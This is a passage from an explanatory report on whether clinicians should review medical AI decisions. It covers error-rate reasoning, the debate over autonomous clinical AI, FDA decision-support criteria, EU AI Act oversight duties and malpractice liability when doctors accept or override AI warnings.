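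A hospital can also review only the doubtful cases. Suppose the software's confidence splits the 1,000 recommendations into two halves, with 1.5% wrong in the confident half and 14.5% in the other, or 8% overall. (Decision2Care, the diagnostic agent that logs its decisions, was wrong in 1.5% of the cases it handled itself.) If the reviewers who catch 40% of errors see only the doubtful half, about 72 errors remain, fewer than if they reviewed everything or nothing. This works only if the software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and a model that lacks a crucial fact can be highly confident in a wrong answer.

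The formula counts every error equally. In the first example, reviewers corrected 32 errors and introduced 46. Review would still reduce total harm if the corrected errors were, on average, at least one and a half times as harmful as the introduced ones. That could easily be true of a reviewer who misses small mistakes but stops a tenfold overdose.

The formula also leaves out time. A correct antibiotic order may come too late if it waits an hour for a signature. The formula doesn't distinguish a wrong appointment, which a clerk can move, from a wrong drug that is already in a vein. It also assumes that each case has one right answer. The woman whose linezolid set off a sepsis alert wanted tablets, but another patient with the same results might have chosen a drip.

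Finally, an error rate doesn't show how the errors cluster. A tired doctor's mistakes affect her own patients, while a fault in the software, such as a wrong dose for everyone over 80, can affect thousands of patients across all the hospitals that use it before anyone sees a pattern. A reviewer who sees the same mistake repeatedly can report it, which helps other clinicians' patients as well as her own.

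### The case for leaving the doctor out

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a viewpoint by Ezekiel Emanuel, a health policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, and three co-authors. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it will also be better than doctors who work with AI. They predict that AI will be ready to work autonomously in some clinical workflows, "maybe many", by 2030.

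In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Southwick (2026) quotes Emanuel's reasoning that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. The formula supports his reasoning, since reviewers who caught 40% of such a system's errors would reduce errors overall only if they wrongly changed fewer than one in 2,500 of its correct recommendations.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the evidence behind the viewpoint. A 2024 meta-analysis combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Working together improved the results when people alone did better than the AI, but adding a person to an AI that did better alone made the results worse than the AI's own. According to the viewpoint, this is partly because people, especially experts, tend to distrust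 algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and partly because using AI may lead to a loss of skill.

The viewpoint also cites chess, where an unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers. But those dates imply that for some years in between, a team could beat a computer that no person could beat alone. Chess therefore seems to have been a temporary exception to the rule that a better AI makes its human partner a burden. Medicine might go through a similar period, though nobody knows how long it would last.

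Two of the viewpoint's four authors stand to gain from the future it predicts. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. A hostile commentary in The Medical Republic, *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. It also notes that *JAMA*'s press release called the viewpoint a "peer-reviewed study", although it is an opinion piece. None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to look closely at the studies.

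One of them is a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. Medical Economics quotes its conclusion that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, by the physician Rajiva Gupta, describes what appears to be the same analysis. It reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians without it, and that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

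The seven-point difference is a reason for a hospital without AI to buy it, but it is less useful to a hospital that already has AI and is deciding whether to remove doctors from the decision. Doctors using AI failed to outperform AI alone, but the viewpoint's claim that human review will make care worse requires evidence that they did worse.

Other studies have found that clinicians and AI do best together. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* summarises one in which a clinician and a single language model diagnosed more accurately together than either did alone. *Human-AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports on a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. People may also get better at working with AI. BMJ Digital Health & AI notes that many participants in the studies where AI alone did better had never used advanced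 generative AI.

### Simulated records and real wards

MIRA, an AI agent developed at Dresden University of Technology and other German institutions, does work that is closer to hospital practice than answering exam questions. Given an emergency department case, it takes a history, orders tests, interprets the results and prepares treatment decisions. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, it can choose from more than 85,000 options across 11 tools. In a study published in *Nature* in June 2026, physicians worked on 311 of MIRA's cases. Gupta reports that MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of them correctly and the physicians 78.1%, a difference of about 30 patients. MIRA ran on models that were already out of date, so a current version would probably do better.

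MIRA's error rate (w) was 12.2%, but the study compared MIRA with doctors working without it, so it didn't measure what share of MIRA's errors reviewers would catch (c) or what share of its right answers they would spoil (d). If reviewers caught 40% of the errors and spoiled 5% of the right answers, review would lower the error rate slightly, to 11.7%. If they spoiled 6%, review would raise it above 12.2%. The study therefore can't show whether a doctor should check MIRA's work. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) presents the agent as a co-pilot.

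MIRA also had no contact with patients. According to Nature Asia, it worked in an isolated record system and took each history by chatting with a second AI agent, whose answers matched the clinical notes. Someone had therefore already talked to the real patient, worked out what mattered and written it down. A confused 70-year-old with possible sepsis can't answer questions as clearly, and the useful information may come from her daughter or the look of her skin.

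This gap is common in medical AI research. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) cites a review of more than 500 studies in which nearly half tested models on exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. Even the comparison with doctors can be unrealistic. One study that the viewpoint cites tested a Microsoft system and physicians on 56 difficult cases. The system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

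In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji adds that decades of work on the quality of care have shown that improving something measurable doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. His example is the Kenyan trial of AI Consult.

Emanuel accepts that few of the studies took place in real care. He told Southwick that the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment holds such research back. But regulators will want evidence from wards before they let the software act there. Hospitals could gather that evidence in stages. They could first run the software silently and compare its decisions with what clinicians did. Then, for steps that are easy to undo, they could randomise patients to software that needs a clinician's signature or software that doesn't, which would measure the effect of review directly.

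The American Medical Association responded to the viewpoint within days. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an emergency department to treat them with a language model. He also said that performing a diagnostic test is not practising medicine. According to The Medical Republic, he conceded on LinkedIn that Emanuel might be right about the tasks, but wrote that "medicine is not a collection of tasks".

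That week the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society released *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, the two organizations expect individual tasks to change while physicians' responsibilities, such as exercising judgement and keeping patients' trust, stay much the same. They say the aim is not to preserve every task physicians perform today.

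This reply leaves room for software to act alone, because a doctor can be responsible for a patient without approving each step, just as she relies on a laboratory without watching the tests. Whyte is right that somebody has to weigh the patient's illnesses, circumstances and wishes together, but it doesn't follow that a doctor should sign off on a task that software does better alone. The AMA also has an interest in the answer, as a professional body for doctors.

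Some patients would otherwise wait months for a doctor or see nobody. For them, software acting alone may be an improvement, even if a doctor's review would make it better still. Gupta warns that in India this could lead to AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor.

### Software that already acts within limits

Hospitals handed some tasks to machines long ago. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, recalls counting blood cells under a microscope as a student. A full count took 30 minutes to an hour and was often wrong. A machine now does it more accurately, so a doctor who recounted every sample by hand would mostly add errors.

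Some software now makes diagnoses by itself. The AMA's example of an autonomous service is retinal imaging, where no physician has to interpret the image or report the result, according to National Law Review. The AMA classes it as only Level I, so a clinician still decides what to do about the finding. *Beyond autonomy* reports that another product, ChestLink, screens chest X-rays with 99.9% sensitivity, but argues for AI as a teammate and against AI doctors.

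UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes, tells patients how much insulin to take. The dose must be high enough to control their blood sugar without making it drop dangerously low. The US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how the app works. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting dose, the maximum dose, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose, and sets instructions for very high or low readings. The patient reports readings by voice or text, and the software applies the clinician's rule.

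For example, a clinician might set a starting dose of 10 units, a maximum of 40, and an increase of two units every three days as long as the morning reading stays above 130. After three weeks of high readings, the patient would be taking 24 units, and the clinician would have approved the rule but none of the seven individual increases. Any mistaken increase would be small, and the next few readings should reveal it.

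A language model can hold the conversation, but it doesn't choose the dose. Digital Health Insights relays a law firm's view that this separation seems to make such software easier to validate. According to the FDA summary, the dosing logic must remain deterministic, so the same readings always produce the same dose. The conversation can still cause harm, because if the software recorded a spoken "118" as "180", it would apply the rule correctly to the wrong number and raise the dose.

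Letting UpDoc act may improve speed more than accuracy. The *JAMA* viewpoint cites a 2023 randomised trial in which patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Waiting for a clinician to approve each change would lose much of the time saved.

HLTH (2026) writes that a Stanford insulin trial, probably the same one, supported UpDoc's clearance in December 2025. The FDA summary lists no clinical studies. The FDA based its decision on UpDoc's similarity to an older product, d-Nav, and on tests of the software and of whether patients and clinicians could use it safely. The FDA also approved in advance some changes the company may make later, including a new ceiling on the maximum dose a clinician can set. A clinic that relies on these limits should therefore recheck them after each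 update.

Utah is testing autonomous prescribing. A 2026 AMA resolution records that Doctronic, a company in the state, gained authority to renew existing prescriptions under a pilot project with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. In August, Axios still described autonomous care in Utah as about to take off without any real regulatory framework, so it is too early to cite the pilot as evidence of safety.

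Renewals may be a less cautious place to begin than they seem. A clinician has already chosen the drug, but the prescription may no longer be right if something important has changed. In the apixaban example, an automatic renewal would repeat the outdated dose unless the system checked the patient's age and weight.

### Authority that software has to earn

The AMA published a framework for AI agents with clinical functions on October 13, 2026. Its principle, quoted in a legal summary co-written by Aarathi Kallur, is that clinical authority should be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". An agent that stops performing well can therefore lose authority it once had. The framework isn't binding. It asks four questions about each use of an agent:

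- What clinical function does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
- What evidence shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?
- What may it do, under what conditions and with what oversight?
- Who is responsible for the risks and outcomes?

Hospitals are supposed to revisit the questions about evidence and authority regularly. This position is more flexible than Whyte's statement in August that physicians have to be in the loop. It is also hard to reconcile with a policy the AMA adopted earlier in 2026. According to Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, that policy requires AI tools to integrate with a physician-led team and work at its direction. The two are compatible if a team can direct an agent by setting its limits, as clinicians do with UpDoc, without approving each action.

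The idea resembles a medical licence. Axios reports that Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel propose a licensing system for autonomous clinical AI in another *JAMA* piece.

Booking follow-up appointments is an easy task to let software do without approval. If the software picks a bad time, the patient or a clerk can change it, and the hospital can learn within weeks how often that happens. The main danger is that an urgent appointment, such as a scan for suspected cancer, goes into a routine slot three months away. A hospital could let the software book routine visits by itself, send urgent referrals to a person, and suspend the software if urgent patients start waiting longer.

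Software that adjusts insulin doses needs stronger evidence, since a large overdose can kill. If 300 patients use the software and none has a severe drop in blood sugar, the true risk could still be as high as about 1%, because a 1% risk would produce no cases among 300 patients about 5% of the time. Ruling out a risk of one in 1,000 by the same standard would take about 3,000 patients with no cases. The hospital would have to count severe drops for as long as it used the software. If they became more common, it would have to tighten the limits on dose changes or require a clinician's approval again.

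Good results in people who eat regular meals at home would justify letting the software adjust doses there, but not on a hospital ward, where a patient may be fasting before surgery or have just started steroids, which raise blood sugar. On the ward, the software should start again by preparing orders for a clinician to sign. When a hospital combines several agents, the evidence has to cover the whole system, even if each agent works well on its own. *Beyond autonomy* cites a Stanford study in which a system built from the best individual agents had a diagnostic accuracy of 67.7%, compared with 77.4% for a different combination.

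Stopping life support is different because software could hardly earn the authority to do it. When doctors turn off a ventilator because a model predicts death, the patient usually dies, so the prediction looks correct even if the patient would have recovered. Nobody can reverse such an error or detect it from the results. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't settle whether to stop, because two patients with the same small chance of surviving with severe disability may want opposite things. When a patient can't speak, the family needs someone to talk to about what she would have chosen. Software could still prompt that conversation or estimate the chance of recovery for the people having it.

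### How payment could reward autonomy

How much authority software gets may depend on payment as well as evidence. American hospitals have had little financial reason to let software act alone because, according to epocrates' summary of the *JAMA* viewpoint, reimbursement has no category for care delivered without a clinician. That may change. The AMA has proposed billing codes for "clinically meaningful algorithmic analyses", which would let hospitals charge for software that interprets scans, laboratory results or heart rhythms without a physician doing the analysis. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, has separately proposed a temporary payment category for clinical AI in its outpatient rules for 2027.

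National Law Review expects the AMA's codes to affect autonomous software most. This could influence what companies build. A risk score that a nurse and doctor discuss might earn nothing by itself, while a similar model that states a diagnosis could earn a fee each time it runs. A company might then add the diagnosis to earn the fee, whether or not it improves care. Paying per analysis also rewards hospitals for running the software more often, including on patients who don't need it.

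Nursing organizations object that hospitals would be able to bill for an algorithm's output but not for the nurse who responds to it. American hospitals include nursing in the room charge. One analysis found 158,475 billable items at a large academic medical center, none for inpatient nursing. Rebecca Love, who founded the Commission for Nurse Reimbursement, warns that money will go to whatever appears on the bill. If she is right, hospitals could buy more software to flag patients while cutting back on the nurses who check them.

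The AMA uses temporary codes to collect data on how well a new service works, and a code can lapse if no one produces the evidence. The proposal could therefore be more useful as a way to pay for the studies in real care that Emanuel says are missing. To find out whether a clinician's approval is worth keeping, those studies would have to record how often the software is right, what clinicians changed, and whether patients did better or worse as a result.

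## What regulators require for a clinician's review to count

In the United States, whether clinicians can check a recommendation can determine whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device. Companies can sell exempt software without the FDA clearance or approval that devices usually need. To qualify for the exemption, a company has to design its software so that clinicians can judge the advice for themselves.

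### The four criteria

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows companies which products the FDA intends to regulate. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
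2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

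The first two criteria concern the software's input data. Software that reads a radiologist's report can qualify for the exemption, but software that reads the scan itself can't. Repeated measurements are harder to classify. The FDA generally treats routine vital signs from separate visits as information, but hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, which rules out the exemption.

Under the third criterion, the user must be a health professional, which includes nurses and pharmacists. Software that advises patients, such as the insulin app UpDoc, is a device. The output must also inform the professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets this criterion, but a specific diagnosis or instruction does not.

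### What the screen or label should show

The fourth criterion has the greatest effect on design. The FDA recommends four kinds of information, which can appear in the software or its labeling. Suppose a tool suggests an apixaban dose for the 80-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg. The wording on the right is invented:

| What the FDA recommends | What the doctor might read |
|---|---|
| The purpose, the intended users and the intended patients | For doctors and pharmacists prescribing apixaban to adults with an irregular heartbeat. Not for emergencies. |
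| The inputs, how to obtain them and why they matter | Age, weight and kidney function. Use a weight from this admission, because low weight at age 80 or over halves the dose. |
| How the developer built and tested the algorithm | Applies the dosing rule in the drug's current labeling. Tested on 2,000 records from three hospitals. Few patients weighed under 45 kg. |
| Facts about this patient, including any gaps | Age 80, weight 58 kg today. Suggested dose 2.5 mg twice a day. No recent kidney test on record. |

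The last row would do the most to prevent the wrong dose. The third row could run to several pages, since the FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the test data resemble their own patients. No doctor will read that much before each signature, so the agency recommends showing the most relevant facts first, with more detail available on request. Companies can use a different approach if it also allows independent review, and some may need to test whether users understand the screen.

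Software meant for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion even if its screen is very informative, because the FDA considers a clinician unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the new guidance on January 6, 2026 and a corrected version on January 29. The statute behind it stayed the same, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out, but the FDA changed its position on software that makes a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

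It is sensible for the FDA to tolerate tools that recommend a single option when only one is appropriate, because a rule that favours lists gives developers a reason to add a second drug that nobody should choose. But the developer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees a single drug gets no reminder that others exist. The tolerance is also less secure than an exemption, because the tool is still legally a device and the FDA could start enforcing the rules without a new law.

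The FDA also moved its objection to time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach to such software is unchanged and that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions are time-critical. The objection fits the fourth criterion better because an urgent recommendation can still be a recommendation, but the clinician lacks time to check it.

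One of the FDA's examples comes closest to setting a time limit. The agency would tolerate a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event, but would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The alerts at Stanford and Kaiser also predict events less than 24 hours ahead, so the FDA would probably regulate both. The FDA also lists as a device any software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to alert staff to a deteriorating patient. An alert that prompts a discussion therefore isn't exempt just because it lets clinicians decide what to do.

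### Three tools under the guidance

A discharge-planning prompt is the easiest to classify. The FDA gives two examples that are exempt if clinicians can review the basis for the suggestions. One suggests assessments to do before discharge, such as a pain assessment, and the other gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up for the discharge papers. A nurse usually has time to compare such suggestions with the chart. Adding a prediction could make the software a regulated device, because the FDA regulates software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure as a device. A single product can combine exempt and regulated functions, so a company might need clearance for the prediction but not for the discharge prompts.

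A sepsis alert that needs action within minutes is a device. The FDA names sepsis in its example of software that detects a life-threatening condition and alerts a professional. Such software gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. Requiring a doctor to confirm the alert wouldn't make it exempt, because that wouldn't give her more time to examine its basis.

A language model's treatment suggestion may or may not meet the criteria. Suppose a model reads the notes of a patient with a bladder infection and suggests an antibiotic, with links to a guideline and two studies. It can meet the first two criteria if it uses only notes and test results. It should also meet the third if the decision isn't urgent and the model either lists the reasonable options or gives the only appropriate one. Whether it meets all the criteria then depends on the sources.

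The FDA's examples suggest that links to sources alone aren't enough. The agency classifies a hypothetical tool for choosing depression treatments as a device, partly because users can't open the full study reports and partly because the software doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient. It would also regulate a tool that generates a specific diagnosis from information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources.

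A language model may select the antibiotic from patterns in its training data and then find a guideline that agrees. A doctor who reads that guideline is checking a justification that may differ from the actual basis of the suggestion. A tool has a stronger case for exemption if it retrieves the current guideline first, quotes the passage it applied and shows which facts about the patient match. Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, so a company with such a tool must rely on examples that mostly describe simpler software.

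### A promise of review, and whether anyone keeps it

The fourth criterion concerns what a company intends clinicians to be able to do, so a tool can stay out of the FDA's premarket process even if clinicians rarely catch its errors. If staff catch most of the errors at one hospital and hardly any at another, the tool is exempt at both. The FDA may expect a company to test the tool's screen on users, but the guidance doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch.

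The FDA argues that automation bias gets worse when people have to act urgently, so it refuses the exemption to time-critical software. If clinicians have time and enough information, the agency expects them to rely on their own judgement. It also has to apply the test Congress wrote, which is about intent. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) also points to an economic motive, describing the new guidance as part of an effort to promote wider use of digital health products and bring them to market faster.

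However, time and information don't guarantee a good review. Physicians in the first Pakistani trial had both, as well as training in AI, but planted errors still lowered their scores.

Critics object more broadly that rules requiring human oversight can make weak software look acceptable. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because companies can use it to reassure people without showing what the human achieves. They quote Green's argument that government policies requiring human oversight "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid responsibility for the harm. Wilson and colleagues see a similar incentive in European data protection law, where some rights apply only if a decision is based solely on automated processing, so adding a person, even one who changes nothing, can remove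 those protections.

Green's argument was about government algorithms, and it is weaker for some hospital software. A drug interaction warning based on the current label is easy to check, and requiring FDA clearance for every such warning would delay useful tools for little gain in safety. The law also lets the government withdraw the exemption from software reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, after notice and a comment period. Regulation as a device does not guarantee a clinical trial either, since the FDA's summary of its decision on UpDoc lists no clinical studies.

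The objection is much stronger for a tool whose errors are hard to spot, such as one that writes a fluent treatment plan but leaves out a relevant allergy. For these tools, the FDA could ask companies to plant errors in a test version and report how many typical users catch. This would modestly extend the user testing the FDA already mentions and give hospitals a figure to compare with their own. Until then, a hospital shouldn't take an exemption as evidence that its staff can review the tool's recommendations well.

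### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, a clinician's review doesn't exempt a medical device from the rules for "high-risk" AI, which themselves require human oversight. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent assessment under EU device law. This covers the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices but may exclude some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves. Under the 2026 amendments, a function that only adds convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

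The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the oversight duty. Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, including through a suitable screen. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Signing drafts without reading them is arguably foreseeable misuse, so a company would be unwise to design only for doctors who read carefully.

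Paragraph 3 divides the work between the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. The provider has to build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. For a sepsis tool, the company might include a way to dismiss alerts and specify that the hospital should train its nurses and decide who responds. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

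Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- **(a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults.** Nurses using a sepsis model like Epic's would need to know that its scores are unreliable before the blood count arrives.
- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act mentions in particular systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as most hospital AI does.
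- **(c) Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 30 out of 100, for instance, need not mean a 30% risk.
- **(d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** A doctor can't easily do this if rejecting a drafted order takes ten clicks and signing it takes one.
- **(e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.** On a ward, the screen should then show that the tool is off, or staff may take the absence of alerts as good news.

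Point (b) requires little, since people can know about a bias and still have it. Point (d) gives people the power to override a recommendation but does not require anyone to review it. Paragraph 5 of Article 14 does require a review for certain biometric systems, where at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. The article has no equivalent requirement for drug orders, so it could allow software to act by itself under a clinician's supervision, if the supervision matched the risk.

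### When the European duties begin

Article 14 doesn't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Already in force | Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI |
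| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already provides equal protection |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties, including Article 14, begin for AI in medical devices and other products covered by Annex I |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

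The amended Act weakened the training duty. Organisations originally had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee any particular level.

Systems on the market before August 2, 2028 have to meet the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. The European Union applies this exemption to each type and model, so if a company lawfully sells one copy of a sepsis tool in July 2028, it can keep selling the unchanged tool in 2029. A hospital that buys the tool then might not get the new oversight features, though EU device law would still apply. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch early and put off major improvements. Public hospitals may get some protection from the 2030 deadline if they count as public authorities.

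A proposal to move medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk regime could have reduced the duties before they took effect, but it failed. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (March 2026) opposed the proposal, warning that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says the industry had wanted companies to meet the AI requirements through device law alone.

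That argument now continues in the revision of device law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee backed removing overlapping AI requirements on December 3, 2026. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in testing, but the concern is reasonable if device law ends up with weaker oversight rules than Article 14. The committee's position isn't law, and 2028 remains the date to plan for.

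### Discrimination through decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also prohibits American hospitals from discriminating in health programs that receive federal funding. A 2024 rule under that section covers "patient care decision support tools", whether or not the FDA regulates them. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that these include software and paper tools, such as a triage flowchart.

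The rule prohibits discrimination through such tools on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Age can be a valid input, as it is in apixaban dosing, so a hospital that finds it in a tool still needs to check whether its use is discriminatory.

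The rule still appears to stand. In October 2025, a federal court struck down its provisions on gender identity, and in June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said it would continue to enforce the protections the court had left in place. The HHS notice doesn't mention decision tools, and it is uncertain how actively the department will enforce the rule's provisions on them. The American College of Radiology noted around the 2025 compliance deadline that the department had reorganised and removed several online compliance resources.

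A clinician's review is a poor safeguard against a tool that misses more deteriorating patients in one group than in another. A doctor who sees one patient at a time may find each recommendation reasonable and never notice the difference. The hospital has to look for it in the combined records of many patients.

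## Who is responsible when a patient is harmed

When a patient is harmed, it helps to ask separately who made the decision, who could have prevented the harm and who pays, because the answers can differ. Suppose an 80-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg takes an apixaban dose that the software copied from her old prescription. It is twice the recommended dose, and she has a serious bleed. Her doctor made the decision by signing the order. But the software company could have prevented the harm by showing where the dose came from, and the hospital might have found the fault by testing the software before using it. If the family sues, an insurer will probably pay.

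Leaving the decision to a clinician ensures only that a person made it. The clinician may have had little chance of preventing the harm but may still be the easiest party to sue.

### A suspicious thyroid nodule

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), an article in *The BMJ*, describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound. The doctor thinks a nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. She can accept the warning and order a biopsy, or override it. Overriding takes more work, because she has to document why she isn't doing a biopsy and reassure the patient.

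| | The nodule is cancer | The nodule is a harmless cyst |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the warning | The patient gets an earlier diagnosis. The doctor risks little unless the biopsy goes wrong. | The patient has an unnecessary biopsy, and perhaps surgery. The doctor may have to explain why she set aside her own examination. |
| She overrides the warning | The patient's treatment starts late. The patient can sue over the delay, and the warning is on record. | The patient avoids a biopsy. The doctor has done extra paperwork. |

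An unnecessary biopsy usually causes only discomfort and worry, so few patients would sue over one. Unnecessary surgery is much worse because it can damage the nerves to the voice box, and patients who lose the whole thyroid have to take hormone tablets for life. A doctor who had thought all along that the nodule was a cyst would find the surgery hard to defend.

The doctor is at greatest legal risk if she overrides the warning and the nodule turns out to be cancer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors in this position could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The court will know that the software was right, but being wrong isn't enough to make her liable. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) explains that malpractice law is usually based on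 fault, and that courts rely on experts to judge whether a doctor met the accepted standard of care. She has a reasonable defence if she recorded the features that made the nodule look like a cyst, but not if she dismissed the warning without looking again.

If a doctor overrides the AI's warning about a nodule and it turns out to be a cyst, she gets no credit. The patient may never learn that she spared him a biopsy, and a hospital that treats every override as a problem may even count the override against her.

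These risks push doctors towards biopsies. Suppose that missing a cancer is *k* times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. If *p* is the probability of cancer, skipping the biopsy has an expected cost of *kp*, and doing it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The biopsy is therefore the better choice if:

p > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

If a missed cancer is 10 times as bad for the patient as an unnecessary biopsy (*k* = 10), a biopsy makes sense when the probability of cancer is above about 9%. But the doctor could face a lawsuit over a missed cancer and almost nothing over an unnecessary biopsy. If *k* is 50 for her, she is safer ordering the biopsy at any probability above about 2%. She would then protect herself by ordering a biopsy for a patient with a 5% chance of cancer, even though he would be better off without it. These figures are invented, and *k* may be quite low for some patients because many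 small thyroid cancers grow slowly. But a recorded AI warning probably raises *k* for the doctor without changing it for the patient.

### When a team receives a prompt and nobody acts

A patient can be harmed after software prompts clinicians to discuss him, even though none of them made a decision. Suppose his risk score crosses the threshold, and the software alerts his nurse, the charge nurse and two junior doctors. Each assumes someone else is dealing with it. Nobody goes to the bedside, and five hours later his heart stops.

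Any of the four people who received the alert could have checked on the patient, and the hospital could have named one person to respond and another as backup. The family's lawyer would probably start with the list of recipients. The nurse assigned to the patient would find it hard to argue that checking on him was someone else's job. A junior doctor who was covering several wards and had reason to think the nurse would call would have a better argument.

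The family would also have to show that a bedside visit would probably have changed the outcome. That is difficult when, as at Stanford, most alerts are false and the evidence shows no clear effect on deaths. The family's strongest claim may be against the hospital, which installed a warning system without making sure that anyone would respond.

Naming a person in the prompt makes this failure less likely but also makes that person easier to blame. If the AI prompts Nurse Lee to call the doctor by 11 a.m., the hospital has to make sure she can leave her other patients long enough to do it.

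### Suing the clinician, the hospital or the maker

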